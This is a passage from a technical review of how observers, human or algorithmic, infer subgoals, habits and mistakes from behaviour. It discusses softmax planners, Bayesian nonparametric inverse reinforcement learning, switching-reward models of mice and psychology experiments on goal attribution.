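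Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person chooses a whole policy at once, with a probability proportional to exp(βJ), where J is the policy's expected total reward. Good policies are still more probable than bad ones, but someone who has taken the long route before will probably take it again. Suppose the person in the corridor chooses a routine based on the reward from a single walk. Including the needless visit multiplies the routine's probability by exp(−4β) only once, because every later visit follows from the same routine. At β = 1, the evidence favours a subgoal over a mistake by a factor of 55 after one walk, and by the same factor after a hundred. If each visit were an independent slip, the factor after a hundred walks would be 55¹⁰⁰.

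Some evidence supports the assumption that people's mistakes are consistent. Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on people playing Overcooked, a game where two players cook and deliver soup together. The model predicted the players' actions far better than the softmax rule, and about as well as a model trained by imitation on much more data. The players' objective was known, so the test shows that mistakes in this game recur, but it doesn't show how well an observer could tell recurring mistakes from unknown subgoals.

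### Habits and false beliefs

A habit of turning in at the fourth alcove predicts the visit exactly as well as a subgoal there does. So does a mistaken belief that the alcove is the way out, if the person never learns from finding that it isn't or forgets by the next day. The likelihood ratio for each walk is then 1, so the observer's odds of subgoal versus habit stay the same after any number of identical walks.

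Suppose the observer's initial odds are 20 for a slip, 1 for a subgoal and 2 for a habit. With β fitted as before, two walks change them to 20, about 670 and about 1,330. The probability of a slip is now 1 per cent, but the probability of a subgoal is only a third and can never rise above that, however many identical walks follow. An observer who had left out the habit would put the subgoal at 97 per cent after the same two walks, and would grow more certain with each further walk without becoming any more likely to be right.

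*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this form for a different task, in which a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of paying out. A biased user misperceives some of the outcomes. If an option pays out half the time and the user overlooks one win in five, they see wins on 40 per cent of tries and choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the option really paid out 40 per cent of the time. However long an observer watches the choices, their posterior probability that the user is biased therefore equals their prior. The proof assumes that the observer doesn't know the true payout rates and that the bias stays the same over time. It is still an open question whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the user currently believes.

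The walks alone don't settle the question, so the observer has to rely on background knowledge, which people do readily. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues told participants about a new employee whose office door jams if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Someone warns him, but he turns it that way anyway and traps a colleague inside. The story had two versions, which differed only in which way the knobs at the man's home turned. Forty-one participants chose whether to explain his action as habit, an accident or a wish to trap the colleague. When his knobs at home turned counter-clockwise, 32 chose habit, 8 an accident and 1 the wish to trap. When they turned clockwise, 9 chose habit, 27 an accident and 5 the wish to trap.

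People may still give habits too little weight. In another of these experiments, participants watched a commuter take the same route home either twice or eight times, and then a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94 per cent expected the commuter to use the shortcut, as did 86 per cent of those who had seen eight. Gershman and colleagues compare this with a study of people navigating a virtual maze, most of whom missed half of the shortcuts that opened after nine repetitions. An observer who underestimates habit in this way would presumably interpret too many habitual detours as errands.

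A detour can also result from a false belief or an attempt to avoid temptation. Evans and colleagues showed people a walker taking a longer route to a vegetarian café, which avoided a doughnut shop. Participants who knew that the walker was well informed and had gone to the café before gave their highest ratings to the explanation that the walker was avoiding temptation. Other participants, who had no such background, saw a version in which a noodle shop on the longer route was closed. When asked to write their own explanations, they more often suggested that the walker had wrongly thought the noodle shop was open or simply preferred that route. If the walker is avoiding temptation, the detour is a sensible plan for someone who doesn't trust their later self, even though it passes nothing they want. "Subgoal" and "mistake" therefore don't cover every detour, even before habits are considered.

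Some methods build a systematic error into the planner from the start. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people act nearly optimally given their beliefs about the effects of their actions, and that those beliefs may be wrong. In simulations and a study with 12 users, this assumption made models of people's intentions more accurate. Such a method would identify some mistakes that the softmax rule can only treat as noise or as preferences, but not a habit that the person knows to be pointless.

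### Subgoals that cost nothing

The opposite problem arises when a subgoal lies on the shortest path, such as the noticeboard, which the person passes anyway. Each walk again multiplies the odds by exactly 1, so an observer who starts at 1 to 20 against the noticeboard has the same odds after a thousand walks. In the corridor, the observer can only detect subgoals that take the person off the shortest path.

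Open spaces are a little more informative, because there is often more than one shortest route. Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent that can move only horizontally or vertically and whose first move is up. Of the three goals above it, one is to the left, one is directly above and one is to the right. Moving up fits an optimal plan for each goal, but it favours the one directly above, because an agent heading for either of the others could just as well have started by moving sideways.

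A subgoal can gain support in the same way. Suppose two equally short routes cross a hall and only one passes the noticeboard. Someone with no interest in the noticeboard takes that route half the time, so each such crossing at most doubles the odds in favour of the subgoal. If the odds start at 1 to 20, the subgoal needs at least five such crossings in a row to become the more probable explanation, and at least six to gain as much support as one detour in the corridor provides at β = 1. Nakahashi and colleagues' participants made inferences of this kind in the warehouse, picking out the right items although every path was efficient.

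This weaker evidence is also easier to explain away. People often settle on one of several equally good routes for no particular reason, which Elhadad and colleagues call "systematically biased optimal behavior". Because the chosen route is as good as the others, even an observer who assumes perfect planning has no reason to think such a preference is rare.

### Efficient for what?

In all these cases, the observer finds subgoals by looking for departures from efficient behaviour, so must first decide what efficient behaviour would be. That depends on the costs as well as β. If the person doesn't much mind walking and each step costs 1 instead of 2, a needless visit costs 2, and one visit at β = 1 leaves the odds of a subgoal at 0.37 instead of 2.7, so the same walk is now more likely to be a slip. Recent methods still take the standard of efficiency as given. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards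 via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task to learn as much as possible about the reward. They assume that the observer knows β, and their guarantees gain an extra error term if the assumed value is wrong.

Whether an action looks efficient also depends on which goals the observer considers. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes children who had to get a pencil and were told they could make a game of it. They tended to choose a way that took extra effort, such as jumping. Jumping looks like a mistake to an observer who considers only the goal of getting the pencil, but not to one who considers that the child may also be playing. However, an observer who accepts any movement as the point of a game would have no way to identify mistakes.

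Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, tested when adults accept this kind of explanation. In their first experiment, 128 people watched an animated character called Tim jump, slide to one side and back, jump again and slide to the other side. For 26 of them, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, so Tim appeared to be sorting the balls by colour. All 26 said he intended to do this. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space, and 50 of them said he intended the movements themselves, for example "to jump, and then slide".

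The answers also affected what people expected next. Participants then saw Tim make one more move, which either continued the left-right pattern or broke it. Of those who had taken the movements to be the goal, 36 out of 43 gave answers that fitted a continuing pattern. Among people who had watched the same empty scene but thought Tim wanted something, such as an object out of view, only 15 out of 26 did, about what guessing would produce.

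The second experiment varied whether Tim acted on purpose. When he was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path, none of 30 participants took the movements to be his goal, compared with 14 of 30 when he moved by himself. In the third experiment, Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. When he went straight towards the box, none of 30 participants gave the movements as his goal. When he also jumped away from it, between 10 and 13 of 30 did, with no steady increase as he went back and forth more often. Participants seem to have responded to the inefficiency of the path rather than the amount of movement.

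Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule. Any movement fits the degenerate explanation that the person wanted to make each step for its own sake. But there are so many possible movements that each one has a tiny prior probability as a goal, so an ordinary goal is more probable whenever the path is an efficient way to reach it. With a suitable prior, an observer can therefore use the degenerate explanation only when no ordinary goal fits, as the participants did.

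The experiments support the idea that people infer goals from unexplained inefficiency, but they provide less evidence about how people choose between a goal and a mistake. Nearly everyone judged Tim's own movements to be intentional, and Schachner and Carey excluded the few who didn't from the analysis of his goals. Asking "What was Tim's intention?" also encourages participants to answer with a goal. Even so, many participants who saw the inefficient paths still gave Tim an ordinary goal and explained the detour in another way. One suggested that Tim wanted to put the star in the box but got scared when he came too close.

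## What do Bayesian nonparametric methods assume about the demonstrator?

In the corridor example, the observer chose from a short list of explanations whose subgoals were already named. Someone who watches a stranger at work has no such list and doesn't even know how many subgoals to look for. Bayesian nonparametric methods use a prior that allows any number of subgoals but makes large numbers improbable unless the data support them. ("Nonparametric" means that the number of parameters can grow with the data, not that there are none.) Nakahashi and colleagues use such a prior to model how people read each other's actions, but most research on these methods comes from robotics and machine learning. The prior contains no information about how people plan, so every method still needs a planner, usually the softmax rule.

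### Seating steps at tables

The most common prior is the Chinese restaurant process. Imagine customers entering a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables. The first customer sits at the first table. Each later customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one, with a probability proportional to the concentration parameter η. For the i-th customer, the probabilities are:

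P(join table j) = cⱼ / (i − 1 + η)

P(start a new table) = η / (i − 1 + η)

Here cⱼ is the number of customers at table j. In subgoal inference, the customers are the recorded steps of a demonstration, and all the steps at one table share a subgoal. A step is more likely to be assigned to a subgoal that already has many steps, and new subgoals become rarer as the record gets longer. Eleven steps occupy about 1.3 tables on average if η is 0.1, about 3 if η is 1 and nearly 8 if η is 10. The probability of the final seating doesn't depend on the order in which the customers arrive, a property called exchangeability.

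Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a subgoal method on this prior. Their imagined demonstrator is an odd one. At every step, the person picks a table by the restaurant rule and takes on that table's subgoal. If the table is new, they draw a subgoal for it from a prior P(g). They then choose an action by the softmax rule, using the Q-values for that subgoal. The probability of the whole record, together with its hidden groups and subgoals, is a product of three parts:

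P(O, z, g) = ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ|sᵢ, g_zᵢ) × ∏ᵢ P(zᵢ|z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) × ∏ⱼ P(gⱼ)

O is the record of states and actions, zᵢ is the group of step i, and gⱼ is the subgoal of group j. The first part is the likelihood, which is high when each action serves its group's subgoal. The second is the restaurant prior over groupings of the steps. The third is the prior over subgoals, which makes every extra group less probable because it needs its own subgoal.

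There are 678,570 ways to divide even eleven steps into groups, so nobody computes the posterior by listing them all for a record of realistic length. Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed:

1. For every state the person visited, compute the Q-values of someone whose subgoal is that state.
2. Put all the steps into one group with a randomly drawn subgoal.
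3. Redraw each group's subgoal. The probability of a candidate g is proportional to P(g) times the product of the probabilities of the group's actions under g.
4. Redraw each step's group. The probability of an existing group is proportional to its size times the probability of the action under its subgoal. For a new group with a freshly drawn subgoal, η takes the place of the size.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps many times and record the results.

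In the long run, the sampler visits each combination of groups and subgoals in proportion to its posterior probability. (The published formula for redrawing a subgoal adds the probabilities of the actions, but the joint probability requires a product, which Šošić and colleagues use.) All the planning happens at the start. In one comparison, the setup took 15 seconds and each round of sampling took 0.2 seconds. Three older methods, which solve a new planning problem in every round, took between 1.2 and 3.3 seconds per round.

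### What decides the answer

The walk with one visit to the fourth alcove has eleven steps: nine forward, one into the alcove and one out. The observer compares two groupings. In the first, all eleven steps have the exit as their subgoal, so the step into the alcove was a slip. In the second, the step into the alcove forms its own group, with the alcove as its subgoal. Moving one step from a group of n steps into a new group multiplies the prior probability by η/(n − 1), which is η/10 here. If all eleven places on the walk are equally plausible as the new subgoal, choosing the alcove multiplies it by a further 1/11. The prior odds of the second grouping against the first are therefore η to 110.

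With the same step costs as before, the softmax rule multiplies these odds by exp(4β). The conclusion changes from slip to subgoal at β = ln(110/η)/4, which is 1.75 if η is 0.1, 1.18 if η is 1 and 0.60 if η is 10. The earlier calculation started from odds of 1 to 20, which represented the plausibility of an errand to that alcove. Here the starting odds depend on η, the length of the walk and the number of places on it, not on how plausible the errand is.

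The subgoals inferred depend on both the rationality parameter β and the concentration parameter η. The method also assumes that a subgoal is a single state with a constant positive reward, so it can't represent wanting a coat from any of three alcoves as one subgoal. An extension allows a subgoal to be a set of states with the same features, such as "contains a coat", but the observer has to supply the features.

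Michini and How also consider only the states that the person visited as possible subgoals. They do this mainly to save computation, and they acknowledge that it assumes the demonstrator eventually reaches every subgoal, though not necessarily by the best route. This excludes the person who meant to leave a note in the fifth alcove but left it in the fourth, as well as anyone whose plan failed or whose recording stopped before they reached the subgoal.

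The last assumption is that the order of the steps does not matter. Thirty consecutive steps towards an alcove count the same as thirty such steps scattered over an hour. This makes it easy to handle a task that ends where it began, because the method does not need a single reward function that would make a person both leave a place and return to it. However, people usually stay with an aim for a while, so a single step in an odd direction is more likely to be a slip than a long run of such steps. As Šošić and colleagues point out, a method that ignores this has trouble distinguishing noise from a real change of intention.

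Michini and How prove a convergence theorem that assumes their model generated the record. The loss is 0 if every group and every subgoal is exactly right, and 1 otherwise. As the number of sampling rounds goes to infinity, with the number of demonstrations fixed, the most probable combination of groups and subgoals among the samples minimises the expected loss. With enough computing time, the sampler will find the most probable answer under the model for any record, including one left by someone acting out of habit. That answer is the best guess about the actual person only if the person chooses subgoals and actions as the model describes, and even the best guess may be improbable if many combinations fit about equally well.

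The experiments closely match the method's assumptions. A simulated agent always makes the best choice for its current subgoal as it moves around a grid of 400 squares, where each move goes in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, the agent visited three subgoals in turn. After 100 rounds the method had located all three, although it was still unclear which subgoal explained the steps that would have served more than one. In another experiment, the agent made a loop through four subgoals. The method found all four, while three methods that look for a single reward function never converged on a good fit.

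In a third experiment, the agent maximised a weighted sum of distances to six points and had no subgoals. Michini and How's method still matched the agent's actions about as well as the other methods did. The agent never made a mistake in any of these experiments, so they don't test whether the method can tell a mistake from a subgoal.

### Reward size, corners and the ends of paths

Šošić and colleagues start from Michini and How's method and change both the planner's formula and the prior over groups. They first object that β has meaning only relative to the size of the reward, which in this method is an arbitrary constant the observer chooses. This matters because β controls how finely the method divides a path. A high β requires nearly every step to serve its subgoal, so a wobbly path needs many subgoals, whereas a low β allows one subgoal to explain the same path by treating many steps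 as mistakes.

Their remedy is to rescale the Q-values separately in each state:

Q•(s,a|g) = (Q(s,a|g) − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

Q_min and Q_max are the values of the worst and best actions available in state s for someone heading for g. The best action now always has a value of 1 and the worst 0, and multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, has no effect. β now also determines how much more probable the best action is than the worst. If β is ln 20, or about 3, the best action is always 20 times as probable as the worst.

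The rescaling also helps with a less obvious problem. Without it, the method tends to place subgoals near the end of the recorded path, even if the recording stopped halfway. Suppose someone in a long corridor is heading for a subgoal where they receive a reward of 1 for every moment they stay, with a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 2. Under the ordinary softmax rule, the odds that they step towards the subgoal rather than away from it are about 22 to 1 from two squares away, but only 1.6 to 1 from twenty squares away, because discounting shrinks the difference in value. A series of steps in one direction is therefore far more probable if the subgoal lies close to the last of them than if it lies a long way ahead. With rescaled values, the odds are 7.4 to 1 at either distance.

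The ordinary rule also favours subgoals in corners, for a related reason. On a grid where moves sometimes go astray, an agent in a corner often bumps into a wall and stays in place. It therefore collects more reward from a subgoal there than from one in the open, which widens the gap in value between moving towards the subgoal and moving away. In Šošić and colleagues' example, where an agent moves straight up the grid, the ordinary rule gives surprisingly high probabilities to subgoals in the upper corners. The rescaled rule reduces this effect and spreads the probability along the line of travel.

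Rescaling removes an arbitrary assumption about rewards but makes a stronger one about errors. Because the gap between the best and worst actions is now always 1, the person is as likely to choose the worst action when it would ruin the whole plan as when it would barely matter. This is not true under the ordinary rule.

### Fixed and changing intentions

The second change is that, in Šošić and colleagues' version of the restaurant, each customer chooses another customer to sit with rather than choosing a table, and is more likely to choose someone nearby. Customers can also choose to sit alone. Everyone connected through a chain of these choices shares a table. The implications for the demonstrator depend on what the customers represent and how the observer measures distance, and Šošić and colleagues offer two models.

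The fixed-intention model treats places as the customers. The distance between two places is the expected number of steps from one to the other. Each place has one subgoal, which the person pursues whenever they are there. The changing-intention model treats the recorded steps as the customers, and the distance between two steps is the time between them. In this model, the person tends to keep a subgoal for a while but may have a different one when they return to the same place.

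At the square outside the fourth alcove, the person first turns in and later walks on. The fixed-intention model allows only one subgoal for that square, so one of the two actions has to be an error (turning in if the subgoal is the exit, walking on if it is the alcove). The changing-intention model can treat both as correct, since the person may have finished with the alcove in between. An observer who picks the fixed-intention model has therefore decided that one action was a mistake before considering any evidence about which one.

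Šošić and colleagues give a rule for choosing a model. If the environment stays the same, a rational and fully informed agent would act differently in the same state only if its aims had changed or the observer's description of the state omitted something the agent was responding to. The changing-intention model suits both cases. But the rule assumes that the agent is rational and well informed, which is what an observer of an unexplained detour would like to find out. An agent may also act differently the second time because its attention lapses or because it has discovered that the alcove isn't the exit.

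The recorded behaviour may not show which model to choose. Šošić and colleagues applied both models to the record from Michini and How's three-subgoal experiment, and both accounted for it. One divided the grid into three regions, each with its own subgoal, and the other divided the journey into three phases. Šošić and colleagues describe the results as "two alternative interpretations of the same behavior". On that path, the two interpretations give largely the same account of the agent's goals, because the agent didn't need to do different things in the same place. In the corridor, they would differ on whether anything had gone wrong.

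### Good predictions without real subgoals

Šošić and colleagues tested the fixed-intention model on randomly generated environments with 100 states and ten actions. They assigned random rewards to some states and simulated an expert who took the best action 90 per cent of the time. They gave each method a set of ten-step trajectories and scored the policy it reconstructed by how much reward that policy would lose compared with the best one.

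When only a few states carried rewards, Michini and How's method and the fixed-intention model both did much better than the older methods. As the number of rewarded states grew, Michini and How's method did much worse. But the fixed-intention model still beat all the alternatives, even though the expert was now collecting rewards in many places and had nothing most people would call a subgoal.

This is a good result for predicting or copying behaviour, but weak evidence about what a demonstrator was trying to achieve. The model can give every state its own subgoal if necessary, and it performed well even though the subgoals it inferred did not exist.

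The second test is closer to the question of what people want. Demonstrators guided a robot arm by hand through tasks such as visiting several markers and returning to the start, or tracing a flower stroke by stroke. Šošić and colleagues manually divided the eight recordings into segments and treated the end of each segment as the true subgoal. They measured how far the inferred subgoal was from the true one at every moment. On average, the changing-intention model reduced the median error by more than 70 per cent compared with Michini and How's method. In most recordings, the remaining error was about one centimetre, the width of a grid square.

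The errors of both methods rose sharply at the transitions between segments. Šošić and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which they call somewhat subjective around those points. Whoever made the labels also had to judge from the movements where one purposeful stretch ended and the next began, so the test measures how well the model agrees with a person's interpretation of the motion. That agreement is useful to know, but it isn't independent evidence of what the demonstrators intended.

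Neither test included a demonstrator with a known habit or a false belief. The simulated expert's errors were independent random draws, much as the softmax rule assumes, and the people guiding the robot were deliberately showing it a task. A method could pass both tests and still wrongly infer a subgoal from every habitual detour.

### How many subgoals are there?

One attraction of these methods is that the observer doesn't have to choose the number of subgoals in advance. However, Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that the number inferred is unreliable, even when the model describes each group correctly. Their proof covers a broad class of models that includes the Dirichlet process mixture, which groups data by the restaurant rule and gives each group its own probability distribution. If the data come from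 four groups, for example, the posterior probability of four groups does not converge to 1, however much data the observer collects.

As in the corridor, giving one particular step its own group multiplies the prior probability by η/(n − 1). This factor is small for a long record, but any of the n steps could be split off. Together, these groupings have about η times the prior probability of the original one, however long the record is. So unless splitting off a step makes the data much less probable, the posterior always gives sizeable probability to one group too many. When Miller and Harrison simulated data from four groups, the posterior samples often contained the right four plus a few tiny extra ones.

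Their theorem doesn't strictly cover Michini and How's method. The theorem assumes a continuous prior, under which two groups never have the same distribution. In Michini and How's method, two groups can share a subgoal, so there may be more groups than distinct subgoals. But the counting argument still seems to apply, because a stray step can always get its own new subgoal, and the softmax rule gives every action some probability under every subgoal.

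Many researchers ignore the tiny groups. Miller and Harrison say this may work, though nobody had proved it when they wrote. Ignoring them is risky when inferring subgoals, because it would delete a group such as a single step into an alcove.

Adding a prior directly on the number of groups, in place of the restaurant rule, solves the problem, but only if the model has the right distribution for each group. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that under mild conditions even the slightest error in the assumed distributions makes the posterior probability of any given number of groups fall to zero as data accumulate. This happens because adding groups compensates for the poor fit. In two sets of gene-expression data, the estimated number of groups looked settled at any given sample size but rose as they included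 more data.

In subgoal inference, each group's distribution is the set of action probabilities that the planner produces for a subgoal, so using the wrong planner is like using the wrong distribution for each group. This is only an analogy, because Cai and colleagues proved their theorem for finite mixtures and only conjecture it for Dirichlet process mixtures, and because a corridor with a limited number of places has a limited number of possible subgoals. When the prior sets a maximum number of groups, they found that the posterior typically concentrates at that maximum. Still, the analogy suggests that if the planner can't produce a person's habitual turn, the model can account for it by adding another subgoal.

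A small recent experiment shows that such counts can change with η and the number of sampling rounds. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) grouped whole trajectories by the reward function behind them, using a softmax planner with β and η both set to 5. One simulated expert liked red objects and avoided blue ones, and the other had the opposite preferences. After 500 rounds of sampling, the method had sorted the trajectories perfectly into two groups. After 300 rounds, it had found three groups at values of η from 1 to 5, and four when η was 7 or 10.

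They then added a third expert, who liked black objects. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agreement between the inferred and true groups was 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another, and trying other values of η did not raise it. The first grid contained no blue objects, so the expert who liked blue could only avoid red, and often moved like the one who liked black. On that grid, the method found the correct number of experts but could not reliably match trajectories to them.

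### Rewards that switch

Another family of models replaces the tables with a hidden intention that can change at any step. Each intention has its own reward function, which may cover the whole environment instead of a single state. Much of this work studies animals, which can't report their intentions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a model called SWIRL to the behaviour of ten thirsty mice over seven hours in a dark labyrinth. One dead end supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. In SWIRL, the probability of switching intentions depends on the mouse's current intention and location, and rewards can depend on where the mouse has just been. Because the mice had learned direct routes to the water within the first hour, Ke and colleagues assume that the mice acted optimally for whatever reward was driving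 them at the time. Their planner follows a form of the softmax rule.

They tried between two and five intentions and found that three fitted best, which they call water, home and explore. The first two are convincing because the stretches assigned to them usually ended at the water port or near the entrance, although the model wasn't given either location. The third is harder to interpret. Its reward is high over large parts of the labyrinth away from the entrance, which would make sense if mice enjoy exploring. But a mouse that was lost, or always turned left at junctions, would also end up in outlying corridors. Because the model assumes that the mouse plans nearly optimally, it has to treat this wandering as either something the mouse wants or random noise.

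Ke and colleagues' results suggest that the planner matters here. Their model predicted the mice better when it took account of the last three or four locations instead of two. They explain that a mouse may not know the whole labyrinth and so has to rely on its memory. This explanation concerns how the mouse plans, and it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the mouse acts optimally, but the model can only represent the reliance on memory by making the reward and the resulting policy depend on past locations.

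Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, 2026) reanalysed the data from the same mice. In their model, a small neural network estimates the current intention from the walk so far, and each action then follows the softmax rule for that intention's reward. The model scored higher than SWIRL on data it had not been trained on. When given three intentions, it also found water, home and explore.

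However, the researchers chose the number of intentions, three, themselves. The score kept rising up to six intentions, the most they tried, though more slowly after the fourth. They settled on three partly because the task has two obvious destinations, with exploration as the third intention, and partly to allow a comparison with SWIRL. For recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, the score also rose up to six, but they presented the results for four because further intentions produced segments too brief to name. Choosing the number of intentions by whether people can name them is a reasonable way to get a readable description, but it makes the answer depend on the observer's idea of a sensible goal.

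The scores also warrant caution because the network's input at each step includes the action as well as the location. Its estimate of the intention can therefore adapt to the same action that the model is then scored on predicting. More intentions give the network more room to do this, which may partly explain why the score keeps rising.

The planner varies much less between these models than their other components do. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) lets the reward change over time and builds behaviour from reusable patterns, but it also infers the reward with a softmax planner. Agreement between such models about what mice want is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a mistake in the shared planner could lead them all to the same wrong reward.

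Ke and colleagues compared SWIRL's inferred rewards with one measurement other than movement. They used a second data set, in which researchers recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in part of the brain while mice wandered around an empty arena. SWIRL described the behaviour with five intentions, and the correlations between the inferred rewards and average dopamine levels ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. The higher correlations suggest that some of the inferred rewards reflect a real signal in the animal. The dopamine data provide almost no support for the intention with a correlation of 0.04, even though the same model and planner produced it.

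## What do hierarchical inverse planning models assume?

Hierarchical inverse planning models explain behaviour as the actions of a planner that pursues any subgoals in turn on the way to a final goal. Engineers use these models to infer what a demonstrator wanted. Much of the research comes from psychologists, who want to know what an observer would think the demonstrator wanted. A model can predict observers' judgements very accurately and still be wrong about the demonstrator, because the observers may be wrong.

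### One path, three explanations

Baker and colleagues' models all use the softmax rule and differ only in the goals an agent may have. In the fixed-goal model, the agent heads for one place until it arrives. In the changing-goal model, the agent has a fixed probability of switching to another goal after each step. In the subgoal model, it may have one place to visit before its final goal. Baker and colleagues also tested the heading rule, a simple rule of thumb that uses only the agent's latest step and selects the goal that step seems to be aimed at.

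Participants watched animated agents, introduced as aliens, move around a 17 by 9 grid with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. In one animation, the agent walks all the way round a wall with a gap and then turns towards B, although going through the gap would have been shorter. In the fixed-goal model, this is an inefficient route to B. In the changing-goal model, the agent was probably heading for A and then changed its mind. In the subgoal model, it may have wanted to visit a square at the top of the wall first.

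Just after the agent rounded the wall, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. When the agent turned towards B one step later, both the participants and the changing-goal model switched to B. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, because a single step towards B could not outweigh the earlier evidence against B. The subgoal model shifted only slightly towards B.

In the first experiment, 16 people judged the agent's goal whenever the animation paused. In the second, 16 people saw a whole path and then judged what the agent's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same agent and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation, corrected for overfitting, between each model's predictions and the participants' average answers. It also gives the best-fitting values of β for the first two experiments.

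| Model | Correlation, exp. 1 | Correlation, exp. 2 | Correlation, exp. 3 | β, exp. 1 | β, exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Heading rule | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the first experiment, the best-fitting β depended on which goals the model allowed, so a fitted β doesn't describe the agent independently of those goals. If each step costs 1, a step directly away from a goal adds 2 to the total cost compared with a step towards it. The step towards the goal is then about 2.7 times as probable as the step away at β = 0.5, but 55 times as probable at β = 2. Every model was given the same paths and compared with the same participants' answers. A model with only one goal available fitted best when it assumed an agent that often stepped the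 wrong way, whereas a model with more kinds of goals could treat the same agent as competent.

Instructions may also affect what kind of planner people assume. For the changing-goal model, the best β fell from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest this may be because the second set of instructions mentioned that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. People in the second experiment also had to make their judgements in retrospect, which was harder and may have had the same effect.

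The third experiment tested subgoal inference. Participants saw an agent's paths to its goal bend at a particular square, then chose whether the agent would go directly to the goal from a new starting point or pass through that square. They expected it to return to the square more often when the detour had been long and when paths from several starting points had all passed through the square, and less often when a wall explained the bend. The subgoal model, with β = 5, reproduced this pattern closely. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, while the changing-goal model represented each bend as an arbitrary change of goal and predicted more such changes.

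However, a habit of passing through that square would lead to the same prediction. Varying the starting point rules out a memorised series of turns, because the same turns from somewhere else would lead to a different place, but not a habit tied to the square itself, like that of the person who always visits the fourth alcove.

Baker and colleagues also calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths, without using the participants' answers. In every experiment, the model that made the paths most probable also best matched those answers. The changing-goal model made the paths about 16,000 times more probable than the subgoal model did in the first experiment, but in the third the subgoal model made them about 10²⁵ times more probable. This suggests that participants adjusted the kind of goal they considered to the agents they were watching, as an ideal learner would. Since every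 model used the softmax rule, the comparison does not show whether a different planner would have done better.

The models also share several assumptions that participants weren't told about. The agent's costs depend on the distance it travels, and its moves always succeed. Standing still costs as much as a step, so pausing to think counts as wasted effort. The agent also knows the layout of the maze, so the models can't represent someone who mistakes an alcove for the exit. Baker and colleagues argue that people probably bring most of these assumptions to the task, and they call for direct tests.

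### Shopping lists in a warehouse

Nakahashi and colleagues allow several subgoals per trip and several possible sets of subgoals per destination. In their warehouse, each job has a destination and one or more "item lists", and the worker follows one list on each trip. The observer sees several trips and must infer how many lists there are and what is on them.

For a path s and a sequence of subgoals g = (g₁, g₂, …), ending with the destination, the likelihood is:

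P(s|g) = ∏ₘ ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, gₘ)

The model cuts the path wherever the worker reaches the current subgoal. The inner product multiplies the softmax probabilities of the steps in one stretch, assuming the worker is heading for that stretch's subgoal, and the outer product multiplies the results across stretches. Inefficient steps still have some probability, but if the path misses a subgoal or reaches the subgoals in the wrong order, the likelihood is zero. So if a worker forgets an item, the model rules out the list they were following.

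Nakahashi and colleagues used the Chinese restaurant process to share information between trips, treating each trip as a customer and each item list as a table. They set β to 6 and the concentration parameter η to 0.015, and gave every list the same prior probability. With η this low, the prior probability that eight trips all follow one list is about 96 per cent.

These numbers determine how much evidence a second list needs. The warehouse has three rows of three items, and a worker can take at most one item from each row, so there are 63 possible lists. Moving one trip out of a group of eight and giving it a particular new list multiplies the prior probability by 0.015/7 × 1/63, or about 1 in 29,000. A needless two-step detour easily outweighs this, because at β = 6 it favours a subgoal by a factor of about 26 billion, as in the corridor. A choice between two equally short routes provides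 a factor of at most 2, so a trip would need about 15 such choices, all favouring the new list, to justify having its own.

Nakahashi and colleagues tested the model on 29 adults recruited online. After practising the job themselves, participants saw eight paths for each of 22 jobs and wrote down the lists they thought the job had. In some jobs the worker had to make detours. In others every item lay on a shortest path, so no single trip gave clear evidence of anything. The measure was the correlation between the share of participants who chose each list and the probability that a model gave it:

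| Model | How it infers lists | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric | Softmax planner, information shared between trips | 0.973 |
| Independent | Softmax planner, each trip considered alone | 0.644 |
| Copy | Treats everything collected on a trip as its list | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Counts the trips that contain each list | 0.267 |

One job shows why sharing information matters. Every path detoured to item 5 but also included other items. People and the nonparametric model inferred that the list contained only item 5. The other models inferred extra lists to account for items the worker happened to collect along the way.

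This is a remarkable match, but the comparison did not test different accounts of planning, because the independent model has the same planner as the winning model and the other two have none. The results therefore support sharing information between trips, but provide no evidence for the softmax rule over alternatives such as a planner with habits. Much of the correlation also comes from clear cases, since participants agreed with each other about most lists.

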